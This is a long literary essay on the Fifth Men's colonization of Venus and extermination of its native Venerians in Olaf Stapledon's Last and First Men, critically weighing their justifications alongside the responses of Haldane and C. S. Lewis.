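# The Fifth Men on Venus: Olaf Stapledon's story of colonization and extermination

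## What happens on Venus in Last and First Men

Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) was an English novelist and philosopher who lived most of his life near Liverpool. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stapledon, Olaf*, he served with a Quaker-funded ambulance unit in the First World War, took a doctorate in philosophy in 1925 and published a book on ethics in 1929. His first novel, *Last and First Men*, was published in 1930 and made him well known.

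The novel is an imaginary history of the future that covers two billion years and eighteen human species, of which present-day humans are the first. It has hardly any characters. Whole civilizations take their place, as De Abaitua notes in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, and the ruin of one leads to the next. The narrator belongs to the last species. In the *Introduction* he explains that he is sending the book back from the far future through the brain of a writer of Einstein's time, who believes he is making it all up. In the preface to *Last and First Men*, Stapledon reminds readers that this speaker is not the author. The distinction matters in the Venus episode, where the narrator reports a mass killing and what the killers thought of it.

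### The Fifth Men

The people who go to Venus are the Fifth Men, a species that the Fourth Men spent centuries designing before growing the first pair in a laboratory. Stapledon describes both species in chapter 11, *Man Remakes Himself*. The Fourth Men were giant artificial brains, each filling a concrete turret some forty feet across, with machinery for heart, lungs and gut. The Third Men had built the first of them as a supreme intellect and had ended up as its labour force. The brains later wiped out nearly all of the Third Men, along with every kind of animal that humans could do without, because they thought useless animals took too many resources to keep. Then their research stalled. They came to think this was because they lacked proper bodies, which left them blind to most of what is worth valuing, and that only a different kind of creature could get any further.

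The creature they designed stood more than twice as tall as a present-day human, matured at two hundred and lived for three thousand years. Its brain cells contained microscopic Martian organisms, left over from an earlier invasion from Mars, that were sensitive to radiation and made telepathy possible. The Fifth Men fought and destroyed their makers, fell back into barbarism and had to rebuild civilization from the beginning. Their new civilization eventually lasted many millions of years and had a population of ten billion. Machines did the drudgery. Lasting quarrels disappeared, since two people who disagreed could compare their thoughts by telepathy and find where they differed. The Fifth Men discovered how to make themselves immortal but chose not to, believing it would be a spiritual disaster, and lengthened their life span to 50,000 years instead.

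The Fifth Men also condemned the Fourth Men's slaughter of the animals, created new wild species to make up for it, and devoted whole careers to reconstructing the lives of extinct creatures, among which the narrator lists the brontosaurus, the hippopotamus and the Englishman. In time they learned to enter the minds of the dead and relive past events. This made them wretched, because if the past still exists, so does all the pain in it. The whole species was still in despair when its astronomers noticed that something was wrong with the moon.

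### The moon and the choice of Venus

Stapledon tells what came next in chapter 12, titled *The Last Terrestrials* in the Standard Ebooks edition. The moon had begun to approach the Earth at an increasing speed, although by every calculation it should have kept drifting away for hundreds of millions of years. The Fifth Men worked out that in less than ten million years it would come close enough to break apart, and that the fragments would soon fall and make the Earth's surface too hot for life. Ten million years is only about two hundred of their lifetimes, and they treated the forecast as a matter for immediate policy.

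The Fifth Men never found out why the moon left its orbit. Stapledon does not reveal the cause until chapter 15, where the narrator mentions in passing that their spiritual development had dragged it away. In the novel's physics, minds exert a slight pull on the heavens, and highly developed minds exert more. The Fifth Men therefore caused the disaster that drove them to Venus, although nobody alive at the time could have known it.

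Within a few centuries the Fifth Men had spaceships. The first had a metal hull about three thousand feet long and was powered by the annihilation of matter. The early voyages killed many of the crews, but later ones were safe enough to become a popular amusement. Settling another planet was harder than reaching it, and the Fifth Men still had to choose whether to adapt the human body to the planet or make the planet habitable for humans.

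They found the first course repugnant. No living person could be altered enough to survive on Mars or Venus, so they would have had to create a new species, and they doubted that it could keep the qualities they prized in their own. (Much later in the book, the Eighth Men face another catastrophe and take this course, designing a dwarf species for Neptune that proves too frail for the planet.) Changing Mars would have meant replacing its lost air and water, which they judged impossible. Venus had a thick, damp atmosphere with no free oxygen, a shallow ocean over almost its entire surface, and poles that were hot but bearable. In 1930 nobody had seen beneath the clouds of the real Venus, and an ocean was still a reasonable guess.

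The Fifth Men first planned to breed plants that could grow on Venus and would slowly add oxygen to its air. Then new observations of the moon showed that they had less than the ten million years they had estimated, which was too little time for plants alone. So they turned to electrolysis, using automatic stations on the islands to split part of the ocean into hydrogen and oxygen with an electric current. The oxygen would stay in the air, and they devised a way to shoot the hydrogen out of the atmosphere so fast that it would never come back. Once enough oxygen had accumulated, the plants would replace whatever oxidation used up. They expected to make the planet fit for people in less than a million years.

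The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts the move to Venus as an early example of terraforming, the remaking of a planet so that life from Earth can survive there. The word did not exist when Stapledon wrote. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already written a story about a flight to Venus.

Nobody looked forward to living on Venus. Its dry land came to barely more than a thousandth of the Earth's and was scattered in mountainous islands. The planet took several weeks to turn once, so one side sweltered while the other froze, and the difference in temperature drove enormous storms between them. Rain fell in a continuous torrent in the evening, and before the night ended there was ice in the waves.

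The scheme also depended on the Fifth Men's false assumption that water without dissolved free oxygen could not support life. Stapledon mentions a careful survey of the islands, the weather and the sea floor at this stage, but no search for living things. The stations were already operating when the trouble began.

### The Venerians

Undersea eruptions seemed to have wrecked several of the stations. Ships surveying the ocean blew up for no clear reason. Then one damaged ship got home, and its commander reported that the crew had drawn up their sounding line and found a large metal ball hooked to the end. The ball consisted of small riveted plates, so somebody had made it. While the crew were trying to bring it aboard, it knocked against the hull and exploded.

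Closer observation showed an ocean full of life, from microscopic creatures to others as large as whales. None of it needed oxygen or sunlight. The animals lived by gradually breaking down radioactive atoms in their tissues. Venus was rich in such atoms, including some elements that had long since vanished from Earth. Several species were intelligent and fought one another with machines. One had come to dominate the rest and had built a civilization on radioactive power. Stapledon calls the planet's natives Venerians.

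The dominant Venerians were about the size and shape of a swordfish. Each had three branching tentacles that it kept sheathed inside its sword and pushed out beyond the tip to handle things. They swam with a screw-like motion, could glow in the dark, and apparently reproduced without sex, leaving their eggs in the mud of the sea bed. They lived on radioactive material rather than ordinary food, and the young took in enough to last for many years. When an individual's supply ran low and it grew feeble, its juniors either killed it or buried it in a radioactive mine, from which it emerged a few months later with its youth restored.

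The Venerians lived in crowded cities of coral-like buildings on the ocean floor. They had some sort of language, made by snapping the claws on their tentacles to send vibrations through the water. The human observers never learned to understand it, and mostly recorded the Venerians' outward behaviour. The Venerians fought constantly, even within a single species. They feverishly manufactured goods of all kinds, even in the middle of a military disaster, and then smashed or neglected them. The narrator describes the First Men in a similar way, though he does not compare the two.

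The observers could never explain one custom. At certain seasons three individuals would suddenly grow very bright, sway rhythmically toward one another, rise on their tails and press their bodies together. Sometimes an excited crowd whirled around them. The three then tore one another to pieces, until only shreds of flesh, the swords and the twitching claws remained. The observers first suspected mating, but they never traced any offspring to it. They also wondered whether it was left over from some lost biological function, or was a voluntary religious sacrifice. The narrator thinks it was more likely something else, which a human mind could not grasp.

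### The war, the killing and the migration

As the human works on Venus spread, the Venerians fought harder. They could not come ashore, because they were deep-sea creatures and would have burst without the pressure of the water. (The narrator has earlier called the ocean shallow, but soundings had found the planet's surface extravagantly folded.) The Venerians hurled explosives into the middle of the islands, or tunnelled underneath and blew them up.

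The Fifth Men tried to negotiate with the Venerians. Stapledon spends only half a sentence on this, saying that every attempt failed completely and that this made a compromise impossible. He describes none of the attempts, which is odd because he has just given the length of a spaceship in feet. The reader therefore cannot tell how long or how hard the Fifth Men tried, or whether the Venerians ever understood that anyone was trying to talk to them.

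The failure made the Fifth Men question their right to be on Venus. They answered that humanity would otherwise die, that they seemed to be the higher species, and that the Venerians were running out of radioactive matter and could not last in any case. Even so, they had hoped to settle without seriously harming the natives, but one obstacle was the war itself. The Venerians appeared ready to destroy themselves along with the invaders, and their larger explosions left thousands of their own dead floating on the surface.

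The other obstacle was the oxygen. As the stations poured it into the air, some of it dissolved back into the sea, where it slowly burned the internal and external tissues of animals that had never had to live with it. The Fifth Men would not shut the stations down until the air was as rich in oxygen as the Earth's, and the poisoning was obvious long before then. At this rate the Venerians would be extinct within a few thousand years at most. People could already walk about on the islands, and the first settlements were going up. The Fifth Men decided to end the natives' suffering by killing them. They built a fleet of powerful submarines, which scoured the ocean and killed all the native animals in it, including the many kinds that had never fought anyone. Afterwards the Fifth Men swung between guilt and solemn elation.

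The Fifth Men then prepared Venus by covering its islands with plants bred from earthly stock. Because there was so little land, they also bred sea plants, which grew into floating continents of vegetation. Even with these, Venus could support no more than about a hundred million people in tolerable conditions, a hundredth of the Earth's population. The Fifth Men reduced their population to that figure by keeping births well below deaths over a long period, so that no one would be left behind. Each of them had lived in telepathic contact with an enormous society, and they knew that a smaller one would make every mind in it poorer.

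By the time the Fifth Men left Earth, the moon looked so large that it periodically turned night into what the narrator calls "a ghastly day", and the tides had done great damage. The migration took several centuries. The settlers brought many other species and the best of their culture.

### The collapse

Human beings stayed on Venus for longer than they had lived on the Earth, but the civilization of the Fifth Men barely survived the move. Stapledon describes its end in chapter 13, *Humanity on Venus*. The first problem was the air, which held scarcely enough oxygen to breathe. The electrolysis stations also sometimes failed to throw the hydrogen clear of the atmosphere, and the hydrogen that mixed with the air sooner or later exploded in one vast flash. These explosions destroyed the buildings and people of many islands and used up oxygen. They ended only when the plants had spread far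 enough for the settlers to stop the electrolysis.

Meanwhile a disease of the digestive organs had appeared. It was rare at first, but within a few centuries it threatened to wipe out the species. Researchers traced it to something in the water. They suspected certain groups of molecules that had been uncommon until organic matter from Earth entered the ocean and encouraged their growth. If they were right, the colonists had caused the disease themselves, as they had the exploding air. Nobody found a cure, and this failure was harder to bear because the riddle of the moon and guilt over the Venerians had already shaken the settlers' confidence.

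A second disease followed. The Martian organisms that made telepathy possible had never fully settled into human tissue, and in weakened bodies they began to multiply without control, as a kind of cancer of the nervous system. Those who escaped it lived in terror of going mad. The heat made conditions worse. The Fifth Men had hoped that later generations would adapt to the hotter regions, but within a thousand years even the polar islands were almost empty, with perhaps two percent of the great residential towers still occupied. Only the sick and dispirited people in those towers were left to watch through a telescope as the fragments of the moon fell on the Earth. The fragments fell later than forecast, though the narrator does not say how much later.

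Each generation was a little less developed than the one before, and intelligence declined. People lost the ability to visit the past, and then to manage their machinery. Accidents with atomic power led to a belief that all meddling with nature was wicked, and the believers burned the books and instruments. Soon only a few island tribes were left, and they did not know of one another.

Over many thousands of years the survivors adapted to the climate and the water. A new variety appeared whose cells lacked the Martian organisms, and without them it regained some mental stability but lost telepathy. Its descendants, the Sixth Men, were small and dull-witted, and lived by digging roots, trapping birds and fishing in the tidal inlets. They stayed that way for millions of years, until an upheaval of the planet's crust raised an island nearly as large as Australia, where civilization could begin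 again.

Another branch of the Fifth Men's descendants went into the sea and became very like seals, with streamlined bodies, legs fused into a rudder, and fins that still had a finger and thumb. Stapledon had the idea for the whole novel when he came across a colony of seals off the coast of Wales, and De Abaitua suggests that their faces may have looked to him like blurred human ones. The seal-like submen hunted in groups with an almost human cunning, and they and their relatives on land sometimes ate each other. For many million years they ruled the ocean that the Fifth Men had emptied. Then a later and more human race, annoyed that they caught so many fish, harpooned them all.

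## The Fifth Men's case for the killing and the objections to it

Once the Fifth Men knew that Venus had inhabitants, they asked what right they had to be there. Stapledon gives their answer in a few paragraphs of chapter 12. They first recalled the Martians, who had invaded the Earth long before and had doubtless thought themselves nobler than the people they killed. The Fifth Men knew that humanity was now committing a similar crime.

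The Fifth Men went ahead anyway. They had argued from survival, rank and the natives' dwindling radioactive matter when they still hoped to settle Venus without serious harm and were asking only whether they might interfere with an inhabited world. By the time they planned to kill everything in the planet's ocean, they had added arguments from the war and from mercy. The question had also become much harder, but Stapledon does not show them asking it again.

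### Necessity

If the migration stopped, the falling moon would end humanity. This is the strongest of the five arguments, because the Fifth Men would hardly have needed the other four if they could have stayed on Earth.

The long timescale changes the Fifth Men's argument, because the moon threatened nobody who was alive when the astronomers noticed it, nor their children or grandchildren. The first forecast put the disaster about two hundred consecutive lifetimes, of 50,000 years each, after the discovery. Stapledon gives no figure for the revised, shorter forecast, but the Fifth Men still allowed themselves up to a million years, or twenty lifetimes, to prepare Venus.

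They were also cutting their population to a hundredth of its size by having fewer children. Seven generations, each half the size of the one before, would be enough. If they had stopped having children altogether, the last of them would have died of old age within 50,000 years, before the moon fell. Nobody in the novel proposes this, but it shows that the killing protected the future of the species. It was for people who did not exist yet, and never would have without Venus, and it did not save anyone who was alive when the danger was discovered.

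A Fifth Man would probably have agreed with all of this and seen no objection in it. The Fifth Men thought "primarily in terms of the race", and they had taught themselves to admire the life of the whole species, which they compared to music, above any one person in it. On that view, the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the deaths involved, whether it came about through a falling birth rate or the moon's fall. Many real people believe something similar. The moon's fall was also nearer by the time of the slaughter. The Fifth Men lived for 50,000 years, so some of those who saw the submarines sail may still have been alive when the fragments came down. They were in danger themselves, but only because earlier generations had kept having children after learning about the moon.

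But if the survival of a species is valuable in itself, the Venerians' survival was valuable too. The Fifth Men needed Venus to survive, but that need doesn't show why they should have lived rather than the Venerians.

It is also doubtful that Venus was the Fifth Men's only option. The literary scholar Chris Pak, in *Landscaping Nature's Otherness*, a chapter of his book *Terraforming* (2016), argues that they could have remade Mars or themselves, and calls their verdict on the killing a premature self-justification of imperialism. His point about Mars seems weak, since the Fifth Men had judged remaking it impossible and nothing in the novel suggests that they were wrong.

 

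His point about the Fifth Men remaking themselves is better. They found that course repugnant, but creatures designed to breathe Venus's existing air would not have needed electrolysis, which caused both the war and the poisoning. The Fifth Men had themselves been designed through some thousands of years of experiment, and they had millions of years left when they began.

The novel does contain a reply. When the Eighth Men later designed a species for Neptune, its descendants degenerated into animals, and about three hundred million years pass before anything like a person appears there again. But the Eighth Men were working in desperate haste for a planet they had barely explored. The Fifth Men also made their choice before they knew that Venus had inhabitants, and Stapledon gives no sign that they reconsidered it afterwards.

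The Fifth Men's own philosophy made their argument for the killing harder to use. For millions of years they had trained themselves to accept that mind must one day vanish from the universe, and that this was somehow fitting. They could answer that they had never pretended to like it, and that acceptance is for things nobody can prevent. But they had since discovered that the past goes on existing. If so, extinction would not erase what humanity had already been, and the death of every Venerian would be permanent too. Travellers who returned from the worst parts of the past insisted that all the delight in time could not make up for the agony of one tortured individual. Anyone who believed that could not justify burning the natives by appealing to the happiness of future settlers.

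### Rank

The Fifth Men admitted that the Venerians might be so far above them that no human would notice. They replied that the same might be true of jellyfish and microbes, so the possibility alone could not be enough to protect a creature. They argued that they had to judge by the evidence they had, and that it favored humans as the higher type.

This is a good answer to the objection that the Venerians might have been secretly superior, but that objection is weak and unnecessary. The Venerians had cities, machines, a language of some kind and mines that could destroy a spaceship, and jellyfish have none of these. The evidence that they were inferior was thin by comparison. The observers could not understand the natives' more complex activities, and what they recorded with certainty was mostly war and wasteful manufacturing, which would have counted against Stapledon's first readers too.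 The Fifth Men's special ways of knowing other minds were little help, because they could enter the minds of the dead only if these were humans or, up to a point, higher mammals.

Other species in the novel had judged by the evidence available and been badly wrong. The Martian invaders pulled some of the Second Men to pieces, found that they had no direct sensitivity to radiation, and concluded that they were unconscious. Later the Martians decided that the Earth's real intelligence was its radio transmitters, which they considered a wretched form of life that had somehow gained control of the bipeds. The Second Men took the Martians for creatures of mere instinct. In chapter 9, more than fifty thousand years pass before some Martian colonists realize that the Second Men are the intelligent beings on Earth, and the discovery makes the colonists more hostile.

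The Fourth Men made a closer version of the same mistake. Stapledon writes in chapter 11 that they saw the Third Men's love for one another, and their pleasure in art and animals, as a symptom of low mental development. They understood that these things were valuable, and that the defect was in themselves, only after long and cruel experiments on their captives. They created the Fifth Men because of this defect.

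Even a correct ranking would not show that the higher species may destroy the lower, and the Fifth Men did not believe that it would. They admired simple minds and had condemned the Fourth Men for killing animals to save resources. They could fairly say that saving a species is a better reason than saving resources, but then rank matters only as a tie-breaker when two species cannot both live. Rank has some force there, since most people would save a human being before a fish. But the Fifth Men were applying it to a people they could not understand, in a contest that they had created and were also judging.

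The Fifth Men's advanced minds were supposed to give them the better claim to Venus, but ironically those same minds had created their need for it by unknowingly drawing the moon toward Earth.

### The dwindling radioactive matter

The Fifth Men explored the sea and found that life there had once been much more extensive, and that the shortage of radioactive atoms was already the main limit on the natives' civilization. They concluded that the natives would die out anyway and that killing them would only hasten this.

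The argument that the Venerians were doomed anyway proves very little, because Stapledon does not say how long they had left. The Fifth Men knew that they too were doomed in the long run. If a coming extinction made it acceptable to kill a people early, the approaching moon would have made it acceptable to kill the Fifth Men. At most, the argument shows that the killing took fewer years from the Venerians than it would have if they had not been doomed.

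The Fifth Men built their spaceships from artificial atoms and could break atoms down for power, so they might have been able to manufacture what the Venerians lived on. Whether they could is unknown, but nobody in the novel raises the possibility. It would have been worth trying as a peace offering, particularly since neither side could understand the other's language.

### The war

A people might well think it has no choice but to win a war against an enemy that will not negotiate and seems ready to die if the invaders die too.

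The Venerians, however, were defending their home. The stations were using up their ocean, and Stapledon's narrator says plainly that the Venerians resented this. They could not leave the water, let alone reach the Earth, so the Fifth Men could have ended the danger to themselves by going away. At first the Fifth Men had the excuse that they thought the ocean was lifeless, but they lost it when they learned that somebody lived there.

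Humans had once been in the Venerians' position. The Martians came to Earth partly to rescue its diamonds, which they held sacred, but they also needed water and plants. In chapter 8, *The Martians*, Stapledon describes Mars as a drying planet where only a small area would bear crops, so the Martians too could have pleaded necessity. The Second Men sent envoys to make peace, but the Martians ignored or killed them because they took human beings for the cattle of some other intelligence. On Venus, the Fifth Men shared no language with the Venerians, so they could not tell whether the Venerians were refusing or had failed to understand them.

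The Second Men also resorted to the kind of self-destruction that the Fifth Men later held against the Venerians. In their last war with Mars, they released a germ that they expected to wipe out both sides, without even discussing whether they should. The narrator calls the Second Men insane at that point, and perhaps the Venerians were no saner. But desperate self-destruction is poor evidence that a people has no claim to its own planet.

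Before that final war, humans and Martians had shared the Earth without reaching an agreement. The humans put up electric barriers, and after a thousand years or so the two species mostly left each other alone. So failed talks do not by themselves rule out living side by side. On Venus, the oxygen ruled it out. The war on Venus cannot explain the scope of the killing, because many of the animals that the submarines destroyed had taken no part in it.

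### Mercy

If the stations kept running, the oxygen would go on burning the Venerians until none were left, and killing them quickly was arguably better than letting them die slowly.

The argument depends on that "if", because the suffering came from machines that the Fifth Men had built and would not turn off. Someone who is poisoning a neighbour's well cannot justify shooting the neighbour by saying that the poison is painful. Stapledon had already written a similar scene, in which the adults of the Second Men, dying from a germ their own species had released, gently killed the children it had crippled. The Second Men had caused the disease but could no longer stop it, whereas the Fifth Men could have stopped the electrolysis, though they would have had to give up Venus.

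The argument from mercy is also hard to reconcile with the argument from rank. To kill the Venerians for their own good, the Fifth Men had to be confident that they knew what the natives' lives were like and whether those lives were still worth living. Yet they had admitted that the natives' minds were incomprehensible, even while defending their own claim to be the higher species. Burning flesh is strong evidence of pain, even in a strange animal, but it is weaker evidence that the animal would rather be dead, especially when it is still fighting, as the Venerians were.

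The case for the killing depends on two of the five arguments, necessity and rank. The natives' dwindling food makes the loss somewhat smaller, the war explains why the Fifth Men were afraid, and mercy bears only on how the Venerians should die once their extermination is decided. A reader who thinks the survival of a richer kind of mind can justify exterminating a poorer one may accept the case if the Fifth Men had looked hard for another way and had good grounds for ranking themselves above the Venerians, but Stapledon doesn't show that they had done the first or had the second.

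### "Terrible, but right"

After the slaughter, the Fifth Men alternated between two moods. In one, they felt a haunting guilt and a disgust with humanity for having saved itself by murder. Together with two older troubles, their science's failure to explain the moon and their grief over the suffering of the past, this pushed the species towards neurosis. In the other mood, they took all three troubles as challenges. They felt the killing had been "terrible, but right", and they had done it without hate and even "in love". The narrator says this mood sharpened their spiritual hearing, and they caught themes in the music of the universe that they had missed before.

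The Fifth Men had long believed that whatever happens must be fitting when seen as part of the whole universe. They had learned to call an event "right" in this sense while still feeling that it was wrong. This may help people live with death or the fading of the stars, but it is no use for judging their own actions, because anything they did would count as right once it was done.

The Fifth Men's claim to have killed in love has some basis in the story. While working, the crews learned a good deal about the natives and came to admire and, in a sense, love them. So they at least did not kill out of cruelty or contempt. But those who love someone usually want them to go on living. The Fifth Men had deliberately weakened that connection, because they held that wanting a loved one to live for ever betrayed a higher loyalty. Pak pairs the passage with a warning from the philosopher Godlovitch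 that respect for nature can degenerate into a call "to kill with kindness".

The admiration also weakens the case for the killing. The Fifth Men had said that they must judge the Venerians by the evidence available. During the slaughter they got better evidence, which favoured the Venerians, but they continued the submarine attacks anyway.

The narrator calls the disgust "unreasoning", and in chapter 13 he uses the same word for the guilt. He may mean that these feelings were mistaken, a symptom in people who had done nothing wrong. Earlier in chapter 12 he applies the word to the primitive Fifth Men's faith in life after death, which he plainly regards as a weakness. But a feeling can arise without reasoning and still be accurate, as when somebody recoils from an act before working out what is wrong with it. The disgust may have been unreasoning only in that it spread from one decision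 to humanity in general.

The Fifth Men also felt guilty about the pain of the distant past, which they had not caused and could not have prevented. The narrator calls that feeling "quite irrational". Their guilt over the Venerians was different because they had done the killing themselves. Even someone who thinks they chose the lesser evil can hold that they wronged the Venerians and had reason to feel guilty.

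The Martians dealt with their guilt differently. Long before they came to Earth, one Martian race had exterminated all the others. Troubled by the memory, its members persuaded themselves that they were so much more admirable than their victims that the massacre had been a "sacred duty". According to the narrator, the insincere culture that grew from this belief eventually ruined them. In their elation, the Fifth Men came close to the same belief, but they never stopped calling the killing murder. The narrator says that which of their moods prevailed depended on whether they could keep up their vitality in hard conditions. On Venus their health failed and the guilt helped to break them. Since this outcome depended on their strength, it doesn't settle whether they were right to feel guilty.

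## Whether Stapledon approved

### Haldane's Venus

Three years before Stapledon's novel appeared, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) told a story about a falling moon and a flight to Venus in "The Last Judgment", an essay in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*. It is written as a broadcast to infants on Venus some forty million years from now. The people of Earth have lived happily for ages on power from the tides, but their tide machines have slowed the planet's rotation so much that the moon has begun to approach. They know this for millions of years and do little about it, because most of them care less about the death of the species than about their own deaths. A few hundred thousand decide that humanity must survive. Over many generations they breed themselves to tolerate the heat and low oxygen of Venus. They send 1,734 large projectiles there, and eleven land safely.

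Venus already has life, built mostly from molecules that are mirror images of those in life on Earth. This makes the native organisms useless as food, except for their fats, and some are also dangerous. So the third ship to land brings bacteria developed over ten thousand years of laboratory work on Earth. They destroy the planet's life by attacking the native organisms' sugars, leaving Venus "available for the use of man".

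Haldane describes the extermination in one sentence. Nothing in the essay suggests that any of the organisms were intelligent, and the narrator has no scruples about killing them. He could hardly have any, because his ancestors bred pity out of themselves, and he has to explain to his young listeners what pity was. When the crew of the last ship cannot have fertile children with the earlier colonists, the colonists use the crew for experiments.

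Stapledon built elements of Haldane's essay into *Last and First Men*, according to Chris Pak in *Landscaping Nature's Otherness*. Pak describes Haldane as proposing to terraform Venus, although Haldane's colonists change themselves much more than they change the planet. Stapledon's Fifth Men change the planet much more than themselves. Stapledon also made the natives intelligent and gave the settlers a conscience. Since he chose to include a moral problem that Haldane had passed over, it is hard to believe that he was simply indifferent to it.

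Haldane did not entirely share his narrator's opinions either. In an epilogue he calls the society on Venus a "monstrous ant-heap" and places his own ideal somewhere between it and the pleasure-loving Earth. But he ends by warning that humanity will perish unless it proves that the individual is negligible compared with the destiny of the species. A reader could easily finish the essay thinking that Haldane sided with the colonists.

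### Lewis's charge

One such reader was C. S. Lewis, who taught English literature at Oxford and was becoming known as a defender of Christianity. On 28 December 1938, he replied to a letter from Roger Lancelyn Green, a student who had attended his lectures, that Stapledon's novel and Haldane's essay had spurred him to write *Out of the Silent Planet*, his novel about a voyage to Mars. Lewis said both works took space travel seriously and had the "desperately immoral outlook" that he was trying to pillory in a character called Weston. *C.S. Lewis' 1st SciFi Fan Letters*, a post on the blog A Pilgrim in Narnia, reprints the reply.

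Lewis did not say which passages he meant. The killing on Venus is an obvious candidate, since it is in both works, but his complaint may have been broader. *C. S. Lewis on Science and Technology* (Poe, 2024) quotes a letter of August 1939 in which Lewis said he began writing because a pupil took the dream of colonizing other planets seriously. He had realized that thousands of people depended on the hope of perpetuating and improving the human species to give the universe a meaning, and he thought this hope was a real rival to Christianity.

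Weston is a physicist who kidnaps a scholar named Ransom and takes him to Mars, where three intelligent species live under an angelic ruler, the Oyarsa. Weston's party kills some of them, and the Oyarsa asks Weston to explain himself. Weston answers that the natives have spears and huts, whereas his own people have science, law and fast transport, and that this gives humans "the right of the higher over the lower". He argues that life matters more than any system of morality and has always advanced by sweeping failures aside. He is ready to kill everyone on Mars so that humanity can live there. His descendants can then do the same on one planet after another, so that the species never dies out. He would feel no pity, and he is willing to die for the plan. Ransom has to translate the speech into a language that lacks most of the words, and his version plainly describes robbery and killing.

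The Oyarsa then tries to find out what Weston loves, and concludes that he is loyal only to the descendants of human beings, whatever they are like. Weston can't love the human body, because he expects his descendants to have quite different bodies on other worlds. If he loved the mind, he would care about the Martians, who have minds too. The Oyarsa accepts that love of one's own kind is a real moral law, but says that Weston has broken all the others for its sake. Finally he asks what will happen when every world is dead, and Weston has no answer.

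The Fifth Men used two of Weston's arguments, survival and rank, and the Oyarsa's question about mind is awkward for them because they claimed to value mind. Otherwise they had very little in common with Weston. They felt guilty about the killing, and they had an answer to the Oyarsa's last question, since they accepted that all mind would end one day. Weston's dream of endless survival is much closer to that of the narrator of "The Last Judgment", who looks forward to his people controlling all the usable matter in the galaxy.

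Lewis objected to more than killing. The Oyarsa says that Mars began to die before anything lived on Earth. The Martians could have built ships and left, apparently without harming anyone, since they would have moved to an empty planet. He stopped them because the fear of extinction was corrupting them, curing some and killing others. By this standard the Fifth Men had probably gone wrong before they met a Venerian, because they were so determined that humanity should outlive the Earth. A reader can be horrified by what they did on Venus without agreeing with Lewis about that.

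Lewis later called the outlook he disliked "scientism". As Poe quotes him, he meant the belief that perpetuating our species is the supreme moral end, even if the species must lose its pity, happiness and freedom to survive. This describes Haldane's colonists almost exactly, but it fits the Fifth Men poorly, since they refused to redesign themselves for Venus for fear of losing the qualities they prized. The definition also doesn't mention how a species may treat others, and the main thing wrong with the Fifth Men's conduct is what they did to the Venusians.

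The definition comes from Lewis's answer to "Auld Hornie, F.R.S.", Haldane's 1946 attack on *Out of the Silent Planet* and its two sequels. In that essay and a later one, reprinted together in *A Scientist Strikes Back*, Haldane says almost nothing about taking inhabited planets. He mentions that Weston wants to colonize Mars. He also complains that the ideology of Lewis's scientists ranges from "Kiplingesque contempt for 'natives'" to Nazism, and replies that few notable scientists outside Germany and Italy became Fascists. So he treats the charge of contempt for natives as a slur on his profession, and does not defend such contempt. He does not mention "The Last Judgment", in which his own colonists carry out the kind of plan that Weston only talks about.

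Haldane's main objection was that Lewis insulted humanity by crediting its goodness to God and blaming its evil on the Devil, when people could improve by their own efforts. He mentioned Stapledon in the essay only as a writer who took more care than H. G. Wells to get his science right. In the later essay, from 1948, Haldane argued that even if the human race ends and hands nothing on, people can still act to make one another happy. The narrator of the broadcast on Venus, by contrast, dismisses the happiness of the dead Earth because happiness "does not summate".

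Lewis's answer came out in 1966 with its last page or two missing. Both men had died by then, and Haldane presumably never saw it. Neither had discussed the case Stapledon invented, in which decent people with a real need destroy another intelligent species and are ashamed of it.

### The author and the narrator

The simplest defence of Stapledon is that he was writing a story. He begins his preface, "This is a work of fiction," and explains that he has tried to invent a future that might seem possible and that bears on how people's outlook was changing in his own day. Lewis had probably seen the preface, since it is in the 1937 Penguin edition, which he mentions to Green.

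The preface reminds readers that the narrator is not the author, but leaves open whether the narrator is wrong about Venus. Stapledon also calls the book an attempt at myth, and says that a true myth expresses the highest admirations of its culture, often tragically. A hostile critic can answer that Stapledon plainly admired the Fifth Men, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts them among the species that represent "higher orders of wisdom". But the same list includes the Second Men, who waged suicidal germ warfare against the Martians, so Stapledon was evidently willing to let people he admired do terrible things.

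The narrator has a motive to excuse the Fifth Men, though Stapledon never hints at it. He belongs to the Last Men, the eighteenth human species, which descends from the settlers of Venus, so he owes his existence to the killing. Haldane's narrator is in the same position. A reader might therefore discount the remark by Stapledon's narrator that the Fifth Men's disgust was "unreasoning". But Stapledon presents the Last Men as the wisest of all the human species, and they share the Fifth Men's belief that even a tragedy can be accepted as part of the whole universe.

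That belief is the best evidence for the charge against Stapledon. Pak quotes Brian Stableford, who says that Stapledon's works "construct imaginary worlds to embody metaphysical theses". If one of those theses is that a wise mind can accept everything that happens, the death of the Venerians severely tests it, and the Fifth Men seem to pass the test by calling the killing right.

Pak sees Stapledon as more detached. He writes that Stapledon explores the beliefs that "seem to justify" oppression for each human species in turn. The plot supports this reading, because the Martians and the Fourth Men had each justified a slaughter before the Fifth Men did. A writer who wanted to recommend the Fifth Men's reasoning is unlikely to have given earlier versions of it to their enemies. Pak also points out that the narrator describes the later settlement of Neptune as "man's attack upon his final home".

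Almost every civilization in the book collapses, including those that have harmed nobody, so the collapse of the Venus colony need not be a punishment, though it looks like one at first. Bad air and disease do at least as much damage on Venus as guilt does. The Fifth Men also got what they had killed for, since humanity survived and thirteen more species followed them. If Stapledon had wanted to show that the crime was useless as well as terrible, he could have let the human race die out on Venus.

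So the novel doesn't support Lewis's charge against Stapledon, but it doesn't fully clear him either. He made the killing horrible and gave the Fifth Men arguments whose flaws a careful reader can find, but no one in the novel says that they should have stayed on Earth and died.

### "Genuine community"

In *Perelandra*, the sequel to *Out of the Silent Planet*, Lewis returned to the source of Weston's ideas. LitCharts' *Professor Weston/Weston's Body/The Un-man* quotes the passage, in which Lewis complains that Weston's obsession was spreading through "little Interplanetary Societies and Rocketry Clubs". In 1948 one such society, the British Interplanetary Society, published a lecture Stapledon had given to its members.

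Stapledon (1948), in *Interplanetary Man?*, told his audience that if another planet had intelligent inhabitants, humans should do their utmost to live in "genuine community" with them, by which he meant that each side should respect the other as persons and not merely use them. Humans should try earnestly to see things from the natives' point of view, and both sides should gain from co-operating. He did not expect this soon. A human race that could not even unite itself would probably take its rival empires to other worlds, where they would tyrannize the natives and eventually destroy them. When someone asked about meeting a race at about our own level, he said he hoped we would not treat it as we had treated "the aborigines".

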